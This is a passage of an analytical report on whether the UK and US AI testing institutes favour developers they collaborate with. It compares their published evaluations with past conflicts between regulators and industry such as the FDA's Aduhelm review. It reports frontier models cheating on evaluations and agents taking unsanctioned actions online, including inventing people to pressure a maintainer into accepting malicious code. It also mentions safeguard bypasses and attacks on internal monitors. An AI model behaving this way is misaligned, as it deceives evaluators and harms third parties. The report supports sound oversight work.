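Researchers who study drug committees can compare thousands of votes. AISI and CAISI have published only a few evaluations that name the model, and most of AISI's concern Anthropic and OpenAI. So few evaluations can't reveal a small bias, but they do show that AISI is willing to publish embarrassing findings about a company it works with.

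### What AISI has published about Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI named few of the models it tested in its first two years. By January 2026, Raconteur, a business magazine, had counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, compared with 22 models that AISI had tested but not named. AISI did both evaluations with its American counterpart in late 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models in biological research, but the testers found several ways past its safeguards. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as the company's earlier GPT-4o. Raconteur's count left out a November 2025 post about tests of three newer Claude models for misalignment, a tendency to act against people's intentions.

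AISI published most of its other early results in aggregate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses research on more than 30 systems, and AISI wrote that it did not intend the report to compare particular models or developers.

In 2026 AISI began to name models much more often. In April it announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation that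 no model had finished before.

A high score in a hacking test warns governments of a danger, but it can also be good publicity for the developer, and the April findings matched Anthropic's own view of Mythos. AISI's reports from July onwards describe models breaking rules, so they are a better test of its willingness to offend developers.

The first of these was about cheating, which AISI defines as using a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. All five models in the analysis tried it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI warned in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that these were minimum figures, because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

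In August AISI disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents went outside their task during a hacking test in late July and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI publicly confirmed that two of the events involved its model.

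The totals of 17 and two make the difference between the models look larger than it was, since most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign. Counting runs is fairer. AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. But they weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

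AISI's findings were much worse for Anthropic, its research partner, than for OpenAI. AISI added caveats that helped both companies, saying that it had switched off some of the usual protections, allowed open internet access and set up some tasks wrongly. These caveats seem fair, and they also embarrassed AISI. The following month, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, not only AISI, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation.

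On 28 September, AISI published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had therefore published an unwelcome finding about each of its two most frequently named developers within about two months. In October, it published another post on Mythos 5, about why the model had behaved as it did.

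### Weak safeguards mostly stay anonymous

AISI discloses less about whose safeguards are weak. The trends report says AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. It also describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. The summary doesn't name either model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that could get past "the best defended systems", and in July it described attacks on the internal monitors of leading AI companies. Neither summary names the companies.

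By contrast, AISI and CAISI were direct about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they reported that its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking. Moonshot has no known research agreement with either institute. AISI named Moonshot in the same month that it left other companies' names out of its summary on monitors.

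There is a reasonable explanation for this apparent favouritism. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and its users can often remove the safeguards themselves, so attackers learn little when AISI names it. If AISI announced that a particular company's private safeguard was easy to break, attackers would know to target it before the company had fixed it. AISI also hasn't always protected its partners. It named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI later described some of their own failures. Still, a policy of naming only non-partners' weak safeguards would strongly favour partners, whatever the reason for it.

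### What AISI has published about Google

AISI's blog lists posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions a Google model, before or after the research partnership of December 2025. AISI doesn't appear to have given any Gemini model its own post, as it has for several models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini may well appear inside posts that compare many models, such as the April post on Mythos Preview, which has charts with results for models going back to November 2022.

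The public learned from Google that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. In August 2025, a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They complained that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part in testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google then confirmed AISI's testing, but the company's statement gave no results.

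Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covered the company's next major model, contained more about outside testing but described the testers only as "specialist independent groups". It said that the testers chose their own methods and that one part of the testing found "moderate" potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters. The company wrote that the outside results agreed with its own and confirmed that its approach was effective. In its announcement of the AISI partnership, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Readers can't tell whether any of the findings in the Gemini 3 Pro report came from AISI, or whether AISI would have described them as favourably.

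The lack of posts about Gemini did not begin in December 2025, which would have looked suspicious. AISI also does research with Anthropic, whose models it names often, while its titles and summaries don't name any model from xAI, with which it has no known research agreement. The table shows that AISI's research partnerships are a poor guide to which companies' models it names.

| Developer | Joint research with AISI | Models that AISI's posts feature by name | Most adverse named finding |
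|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | 17 unsanctioned actions on the live internet |
| OpenAI | Agreed to explore it in July 2025 | o1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned attacks in simulation than earlier OpenAI models |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, formally since December 2025 | None in titles or summaries | None |
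| Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | None in titles or summaries | None |
| xAI | None known | None in titles or summaries | None |
| Moonshot AI | None known | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not block help with hacking |

A simpler explanation is that AISI features models that break records or do something alarming. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the first two to complete a simulated attack, and Gemini may not have done anything as newsworthy. Google may also be less willing to let AISI name its models, or AISI may be reluctant to ask. In all of these cases, AISI could have tested Gemini just as thoroughly, but a reluctance to ask would bias what it publishes.

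The July incident shows how much the public can't see. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, 78 of them with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs, but AISI's announcement doesn't name them. If one of them was a Gemini model, AISI passed up a chance to publish a result that would have pleased Google.

### CAISI's forty evaluations

The American centre has published an even smaller share of its work on partners. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST's wording suggests that this figure covers work under the agreements with developers. The public ones include two that CAISI carried out with AISI in 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If those are the only two, CAISI has published about one in 20. Some of the 40 were of unreleased models, and those could be expected to stay secret. Developers have also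 published a few results themselves, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026) on 1 May, four days before announcing its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In July it published the joint report on Kimi K3 and a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

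According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the best American models and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The report also covers Z.ai's revenue, its plans to list in Shanghai and its stock market value, which had risen about tenfold since January. This would be useful to an investor or a trade official, but it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

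AISI's tests offer a partial check on whether CAISI treats Chinese models unfairly, because AISI tested some of the same models, though it is an ally and works with CAISI. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI's claim that GLM-5.2 was behind therefore seems right. However, AISI did no special tuning to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Neither institute knows these models as well as it knows those of companies that send engineers to help.

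The larger difference is in what CAISI publishes. A reader can find a detailed government report on the strengths and weaknesses of GLM-5.2, but would struggle to find a recent one on Gemini or xAI's Grok. CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it has no confidential information from Moonshot or Z.ai to protect. Following foreign competition is also one of its official duties. These reasons would produce the same pattern even if CAISI had no research partners.

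It is also hard to judge leniency by comparing the results. When CAISI reports that a Chinese model is worse at hacking, it is describing a model that is both less dangerous and less impressive as a product. A finding that American models lead could please American companies and alarm security officials. The finding about Kimi K3's safeguards is more clearly unfavorable, but readers would need similar published tests of CAISI's partners' safeguards to judge whether it was harsh.

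### Pressure from the White House

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing internally.

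The halt was evidently not complete, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, came out the following month. This fits a policy of publicising the shortcomings of Chinese models while keeping quiet about American ones, but two reports are not enough to show that such a policy exists.

By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press (AP). Congress had started asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring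 the centre more prominence and money.

None of this shows that research partners influenced CAISI. OpenAI, one of the two companies that had worked with CAISI longest, wanted the government to preserve the centre's powers and increase its funding. The order to stop publishing came from security officials who wanted more say over testing. If CAISI had already been keeping results private to protect its partners, the White House would have had little need to order it to stop publishing.

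OpenAI may have supported CAISI out of self-interest, preferring a friendly civilian tester to security agencies that could delay its products. Analysts told the Journal that developers might have to change their release plans if they feared such delays. But OpenAI could have had this motive even if CAISI's tests were perfectly rigorous.

Political pressure can also bias testers against a partner, which a check only for leniency would miss. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. If they were right, CAISI's staff had reason to worry about seeming too kind to Anthropic, one of their research partners, and a harsh report on the company might have been safer for them than a favourable one.

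### How many tests would it take?

Suppose a group with no ties to Google tests a Gemini model's safeguards and finds that they fail in 30% of runs, while AISI tests the same model and reports 25%. The gap might be due to favouritism, a difference in skill or luck, and statistics can only help rule out luck.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Together these two choices give a multiplier of about 7.85. The number of runs each tester needs is then

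7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The terms in brackets measure how much each result would vary by chance, and 0.05 is the gap. Larger gaps take far fewer runs to detect. If AISI reported 20% instead of 25%, about 290 runs each would be enough.

AISI's real tests are often smaller than this. In its cheating analysis, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of its runs. AISI would have needed about 2,400 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Its simulated attacks used only ten attempts per model. Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times, but a gap of three or more would appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons between two models that each succeed half the time.

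These last two comparisons are even less useful for finding bias because they are between different models. Models differ in ability, so a real gap between them would not show that AISI had favoured anyone. Developers also give AISI different levels of access, so if it tests one company's model less completely, the reason may be that the company gave it less access. For example, AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of the cheating analysis because it couldn't see all of their reasoning.

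More runs also can't reveal a report that a tester withheld. Suppose a tester examines ten models from each of two companies and finds a serious fault in four from each. It publishes all four adverse reports on the first company and only one on the second. Even if other scientists repeated the five published tests thousands of times and confirmed every figure, readers would still think the first company's models were four times as likely to have serious faults.

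Similarly, if AISI softened a sentence about Gemini in a draft after a call from Google, the published version might be accurate and show no sign of the change.

### A comparison that would help

The easiest useful check would be to rescore old tests. AISI already reviews transcripts, the full logs of what a model did in each run. An outside group could take transcripts from partners' and non-partners' models, remove the developers' names and score them without knowing AISI's scores. If AISI had scored partners' models more leniently, the new scores would differ from AISI's mainly for those models.

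This needs far fewer runs, because both groups mark the same transcripts, so chance variation in the model's behaviour affects both counts equally. Suppose AISI had counted failures in 25% of a partner's transcripts, and the outsiders counted those same failures plus others, for a total of 30%. About 160 transcripts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The group would need more transcripts if AISI had also counted some failures that the outsiders didn't. It would also have to hide stylistic clues to which company developed the model, which might be difficult.

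Re-grading the transcripts wouldn't catch a tester who stopped trying too soon, because the missing attempts aren't in them. To catch that, two teams would have to test the same model separately, one with research ties to the developer and one without. Both would need the same access, the same computing budget and a stopping rule agreed in advance. The budget matters a lot because AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes how capable a model appears. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Using the same settings for every developer would leave testers less room to stop early on a partner's model.

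The teams should also test models from several companies, including at least one with no partnership. If the team with ties found fewer faults than the other team in every company's models, it would probably just be less skilled. If it favoured its partners, the gap would be larger for their models. For Google, AISI could add a comparison over time by retesting stored versions of Gemini from before and after December 2025 and checking the new results against its original, unpublished ones.

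Parts of this already exist. AISI said it intended to have METR independently review the July incident. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others test a small Gemini model on confidential questions, so that the model can't have seen them in advance. A second government's results on the same model would be a valuable check on AISI's, although Google describes the Singapore institute as a partner too.

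## When has a public body's joint work with industry damaged its judgment or its credibility?

Outsiders can't read AISI's drafts or its emails with Google DeepMind. At some older public bodies, legislators and inspectors have read such documents, usually after a scandal. Collaborations that go well don't prompt inquiries, so these cases show how joint work can go wrong, but not how often it does.

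The closest case is the FDA's review of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm.

### A joint team to rescue a failed drug

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears clumps of protein, called amyloid plaques, from the brain. Biogen tested whether it slowed patients' decline in two large trials of identical design, 301 and 302. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an independent committee had reviewed results for about half the patients and thought the trials would probably fail.

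More data had come in before the trials stopped. With that data included, trial 302 looked like a success at the high dose, though the benefit was only 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. Trial 301 still failed, and its high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on a placebo.

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research described the new findings to Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's work on neurological drugs, at a conference in Philadelphia. The FDA later told investigators that such conversations were commonplace. At a formal meeting in June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together in a "working group". Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report on an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce.

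The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation Food and Drug Administration Selected Investigation Documents* (2022) includes the minutes of the group's first meeting. The FDA and Biogen set up a joint leadership team, which would meet twice a week and update Dunn and a Biogen vice-president weekly. Its first task was to use computer modelling to estimate what the trials would have found if they had run to the end. The minutes include a call for "scientific rigor and equipoise", meaning an open mind about whether the drug worked, but also a statement that the team should feel proud to be driving the work forward.

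The scientific question was hard. Partway through the trials, Biogen had raised the dose for patients with a gene that made side effects more likely. Trial 302 had enrolled its patients later than 301, so more of them got the full dose. This might explain why 302 succeeded and 301 didn't, and the patients in 301 who had the most high doses did seem to benefit. The FDA's statisticians were unconvinced. They pointed out that among patients who joined 302 after the change, the low dose had done better than the high one. They also objected to searching for explanations after seeing the results, since such a search can usually find one.

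The statisticians were in the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer concluded that the evidence did not meet the FDA's standard. From about October, after they had raised concerns, they were no longer invited to its meetings. This is probably the most serious finding about the joint work, because it left Biogen's scientists in regular discussion with the FDA staff who were more hopeful about the drug.

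The FDA also kept poor records. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found only five meetings from that year in the official file on the drug, while the House investigators counted at least 40. According to an FDA reviewer, Biogen had kept the working group's records and emailed them to the agency.

### The briefing document and the vote

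Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and the FDA called a meeting of outside experts for November. The FDA and the applicant normally write separate briefing documents for these meetings, but this time the FDA and Biogen wrote one together. The FDA had done that only nine times before, always for cancer drugs.

The FDA showed Biogen drafts of its responses to the company's arguments. In October it asked Biogen to move a paragraph by FDA staff into the company's own section, so the experts read the FDA's words as Biogen's. The statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review later found that the document did not give their views equal weight and seemed to favour approval.

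The committee was not persuaded. HHS OIG gives the votes of its 11 members.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trial 302 alone give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| With all the studies considered, can 302 be the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

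BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reported that members also attacked the FDA for bias in how it presented the analyses. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that members felt the FDA, as well as Biogen, was nudging the favourable trial forward.

### Approval by another route

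The FDA continued to consider ordinary approval until April 2021, when a council of its own experts also gave unfavourable feedback. Within three weeks the agency had turned to accelerated approval. This procedure allows a company to sell a drug before showing that patients do better, if the drug has an effect on something else, such as a tumour's size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid plaques as that predictor.

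In its own 2018 guidance, the FDA had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using amyloid in this way, and Dunn had told the outside committee that the agency was not doing so. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 without putting the new argument to either the committee or its internal council. Dunn, who had received the joint team's weekly updates, signed the approval letter. Three members of the outside committee resigned in protest.

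The FDA had also proposed a label that covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. Some Biogen staff worried about this because they had no safety data for sicker patients, and they feared that the company would lose credibility. Biogen had "NO plan to push back", according to an internal document, and the House committees found no sign that it had told the FDA about these worries. Biogen asked for a narrower label a month after the approval, after doctors had complained.

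So a year of frequent meetings did not make Biogen candid about its doubts. A developer could likewise give AISI generous access to its models and still not disclose its own scientists' worries about a product.

### The FDA's defence, and what it changed

The FDA responded to the House report by saying that its job was "to frequently interact with companies" so that it had enough information for its decisions (Rutherford and Castronuovo, 2022, *Congressional investigators say the FDA’s controversial approval of Biogen’s Alzheimer’s drug Aduhelm*). The internal review, which the agency began after complaints from the campaign group Public Citizen, had already found the contacts before Biogen's application appropriate, because patients had few treatments and this might be the first drug to slow the disease itself.

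Regulators give companies extra advice on drugs for serious diseases, and a company that learns early what evidence the FDA wants can run a better trial. But the FDA's collaboration with Biogen went well beyond the usual amount of advice. HHS OIG identified 152 meetings with companies in the files of 24 drugs, or about six per drug over its whole development. Those files may be incomplete, but the FDA's own review also accepted that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects".

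The timing also weakens the defence. The internal review cited Dunn's view that trial 302 might be "a home run", but the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses needed to tell whether it was.

The internal review did accept that the joint document was inappropriate when FDA staff disagreed so strongly, and that it may have contributed to Public Citizen's impression that the agency had lost its objectivity. In December 2024 the FDA proposed clearer rules for cancer drugs in a draft guidance, *Combined Food and Drug Administration and Sponsor Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing* (2024). Under the draft, the company writes its part first. The FDA then adds its assessment without editing the company's text, and the company doesn't see that assessment until the document is final. A joint document written this way could still save the experts time. The guidance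 was still a draft in July 2026.

The FDA also agreed to keep better records of its meetings with companies, and HHS OIG recorded that change as complete in May 2026. The FDA rejected a second recommendation, to define which cases must go to the accelerated approval council that Congress created in 2022. Its managers can therefore still decide whether to send a controversial drug to the council.

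### Did the joint work change the decision?

The investigations showed that the process was flawed and that the committee received a one-sided document, but not that the FDA would have rejected the drug without the working group. HHS OIG did not judge whether the approval was right.

Several senior officials from other parts of the FDA, including the heads of its cancer and biologics centres, supported accelerated approval, but the head of the statistics office opposed any approval. The FDA's belief that clearing amyloid plaques could help patients also looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021, because a related drug that clears them, lecanemab, received full approval in 2023 after a trial confirmed that it helped patients. That doesn't show that aducanumab helped patients, and we will probably never know whether it did, because in 2024 Biogen stopped selling it and ended the trial meant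 to find out.

The FDA can also be lenient for other reasons. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, although its review team thought the measured effect was too small. The head of its drug centre argued that patients had no good alternative and that the company might run out of money for research. A formal dispute followed, mainly over whether such a small effect was reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients, and the FDA's commissioner upheld the approval. HHS OIG mentions no joint working group like the one with Biogen, though the FDA helped the company re-analyse its data. Sympathy for patients could explain much of the aducanumab decision too.

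The damage to the FDA's credibility is much clearer. Aaron Kesselheim, one of the advisers who resigned, said that such steps damaged the trust of patients and doctors. Several large hospitals declined to use the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen had once projected peak revenue of up to $18 billion a year from the drug, but it earned $3 million from it in 2021. The initial price of $56,000 a year was a large part of the reason. Still, the FDA couldn't make doctors trust its judgment even with full legal authority, and AISI has only its credibility to rely on.

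The case is most relevant to an AI tester when the joint work and the test concern the same thing. The FDA's neurologists helped build the argument for the drug and then assessed it, as AISI's scientists might if they developed a monitor with Google DeepMind and then tested it in Gemini. AISI could also repeat the FDA's treatment of its statisticians. If a sceptic at AISI thought the monitor was unreliable, but her colleagues had already agreed on the wording of a paper with the company, she could write an accurate memo and still have no influence on what AISI publishes.

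The largest difference is that Biogen couldn't sell its drug without the FDA's approval, so it had far more reason to influence its reviewers than Google DeepMind has to influence AISI. The FDA and Biogen also worked together on the drug under review, whereas much of the research AISI has agreed to do with Google DeepMind, such as the work on the labour market, has little to do with any one model.

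But the FDA also had checks that AISI lacks. Eleven outsiders voted in public on its evidence, and Congress could obtain more than 500,000 pages of documents from the agency and the company. A similar problem at AISI would be less likely by itself to put a dangerous product on the market, but it would be harder to discover.

### A study of children that the EPA cancelled

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the use of pesticides. In 2004 it planned the Children's Health Environmental Exposure Research Study (CHEERS), which would measure young children's exposure at home to pesticides and other household chemicals. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group for chemical companies, agreed to pay $2 million of the $9 million cost.

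The EPA planned to follow 60 children in Duval County, Florida, for two years and give each family $970, a camcorder and children's clothes, according to ENN's *EPA Cancels Proposed Study that Would Have Exposed Children to Pesticides*. Critics said the study was recruiting in a poor neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the payment might tempt parents to keep using pesticides. Four ethics boards had already reviewed the plan, according to *Concerns over risk to pediatric participants lead to study's end* (2005).

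The industry's role caused a separate argument. Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the EPA about its research agreement with the council (House Science Committee Democrats, *Science Committee Democrats Question EPA Administrator about Chemical Industry Role*, 2004). PEER, a group that supports public employees who raise environmental concerns, claimed the council had successfully lobbied to add flame retardants and other household chemicals to the study. It also thought pesticide companies wanted the data to argue against stricter limits for children. PEER was campaigning against the study, so its account of the companies' motives calls for some caution.

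The EPA suspended the study in November 2004 and asked for an independent review. In April 2005, before the review had finished, the agency's acting head, Stephen Johnson, cancelled the study. *Statement by Stephen L. Johnson, Acting Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (Johnson, 2005) blamed "gross misrepresentation and controversy" and said the study could not continue whatever the reviewers decided. According to PEER, two senators had threatened to block his confirmation as permanent head of the agency unless he stopped the study.

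The EPA cancelled CHEERS before it produced any results, so nobody could show that they were biased. The council's money was only one reason for the cancellation, and the ethical complaints might have ended the study even if the EPA had paid for all of it. The main loss was information, since Johnson still thought the agency lacked important data on children's exposure.

CHEERS resembles AISI's situation because the EPA let an industry group help with research that could later influence the agency's own judgments about that industry's products. If PEER was right about the flame retardants, the council also influenced the choice of subject. But AISI can't restrict a model the way the EPA can restrict a pesticide, and its research on chains of thought doesn't put children at risk. The closest financial comparison is the Alignment Project, where OpenAI's share of the funding is about the same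 as the council's was in CHEERS.

### The trial of moderate drinking

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had a more serious problem with an alcohol trial. Its alcohol research institute planned to assign about 7,800 older people at risk of heart disease either to have one drink a day or to stop drinking, and to compare their health over several years. Five large drinks companies pledged almost $68 million of the estimated $100 million cost.

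The money was to come through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that can keep donors apart from the scientists they support. But officials and scientists had begun talking to the companies years earlier, hoping to raise the money. The New York Times reported on these contacts in March 2018. A working group of advisers to the NIH's director then investigated, and the director ended the trial that June, a few months after it started enrolling people.

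The advisers concluded that NIH staff had hidden important facts from colleagues, and that the contacts appeared to have been used deliberately to slant the case for the trial towards showing a benefit from moderate drinking. They also doubted the trial's design. It might have been large and long enough to detect a drop in heart attacks, but it was probably too small and short to detect a rise in cancer. Even an honest team running it perfectly could therefore have produced a misleadingly favourable answer about whether people should drink.

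The inquiry found evidence of bias in the study's question and design, though again there were no final results that could have been biased. That is more than the investigators proved about CHEERS.

Like AISI and unlike the FDA, the NIH has no power to approve or ban a product. It still had a great deal of influence, because companies could have quoted a favourable government-run trial for decades. An AI developer could quote a reassuring paper written with AISI in much the same way. If the developer and AISI studied only how often a safeguard stops an attack, for example, they might miss how often it blocks legitimate users or gives operators false confidence.

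The money makes the alcohol trial a much worse case than the Google DeepMind partnership, and no inquiry has found that AISI's staff concealed discussions with a company or promised it a useful result. But the timing of the contacts is still relevant, because keeping a company away from the analysis does little good if it has already helped choose what the scientists will analyse.

### Promoting an industry while policing it

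The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) duties gave it a conflict of interest. A 1954 law required it to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, and also to license the stations and make sure they were safe. Its laboratories did much of the research needed for both jobs.

In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Reactors had become much larger, and the new estimates were worse. The commission didn't publish the update, and the working papers became public only in 1973. By then, hearings on emergency cooling systems had also revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the systems would work as well as the agency assumed.

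These episodes show that the AEC kept alarming research from the public, but not that its scientists changed their estimates to please the industry. The scientists seem to have given the commission answers it didn't want. Officials could argue that a worst-case estimate would mislead people without a good estimate of how likely the worst case was, but they would have been easier to believe if they hadn't also been responsible for the success of nuclear power.

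Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. According to the regulator's official history, both supporters and critics of nuclear power had come to favour separating the two functions.

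AISI doesn't promote AI products in this way, so the better comparison is with the government around it. The Cabinet Office, which AISI has been part of since leaving DSIT in July 2026, wants civil servants to use AI. CAISI is a closer match, because its own duties include both evaluating American developers' products and protecting those developers from foreign regulation. As at the AEC, the more likely danger may be that superiors decide not to publish scientists' honest work. However, neither AI tester issues licences or is responsible for building the models it tests.

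The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had a similar dual role in offshore oil. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety on their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's revenue programmes had accepted gifts from oil companies. A second report, in 2010, described an inspector in Louisiana who inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there and found nothing wrong each time.

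That is suspicious, but the platforms may have been in good order. The gifts in the revenue programme were not directly related to safety. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated put most of the blame on the companies, but it also found that the government's interest in revenue had weakened safety regulation for years, and that MMS staff lacked the training and resources to oversee deepwater drilling. They relied heavily on technical standards that the oil industry had written.

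The interior secretary ordered the break-up of the MMS a month after the explosion. Separate offices took over leasing, safety enforcement and revenue collection. All three stayed in the Interior Department, though the commission wanted the safety regulator to be more independent. A similar split might not suit AI testers, because they would lose some of the knowledge they get from research.

An AISI scientist who writes a paper with a developer is in a very different position from an inspector who accepts gifts from the company he is inspecting or seeks a job there. The MMS could also stop a company from drilling, and AISI has no comparable power over developers. The more useful similarity is that both bodies have relied on industry for expertise, as AISI does when Microsoft helps it with evaluation methods. The MMS might have made better use of the oil industry's standards if it had employed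 more engineers who could tell when those standards were too weak.

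## Which public bodies combine oversight and joint work under written rules?

The FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab went wrong partly because little stopped the same officials from building the case for the drug and then judging it. Other public bodies, including four that deal with nuclear power, medicines, transport accidents and air pollution, have written rules about who may do what when they work with industry.

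### Shared nuclear data, separate conclusions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, also does research with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded by electricity companies. They signed their first agreement in 1997, and the 2021 version ran until 30 September 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*. They work together mainly to save money. Both need to know how metal ages inside a reactor, for example, and neither wants to pay for experiments the other has already done.

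The NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with EPRI lets the two run experiments together, exchange the results and check that the data are sound. But they "shall not jointly interpret the results", and the NRC must decide alone what the data mean for its regulations. The stated purpose is to prevent even the appearance of a conflict of interest. If the two tested old electrical cables together, EPRI could conclude that the cables were safe for 80 years and the NRC could conclude that operators should replace them after 60, without either needing the other's agreement.

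Senior research managers from the NRC and EPRI choose the projects. For each one, they write an annex that sets out the goals, the contractors and what each side will pay. The two sides can also fund projects separately. Once the final report is out, either side can give it to anyone. Before then, nobody can publish unreleased results in a journal without written approval from both managers, so either side could hold up an early paper. EPRI may not act as an adviser to the NRC, or suggest without written permission that the NRC endorses its work.

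The same managers normally confer twice a year to settle any conflicts. Either side can leave a project with 30 days' notice, but the other may continue alone and control whatever it finds afterwards, so EPRI can't end an inconvenient study just by leaving. The same rule would help AISI less, because a study of an unreleased model usually can't continue if the developer withdraws access.

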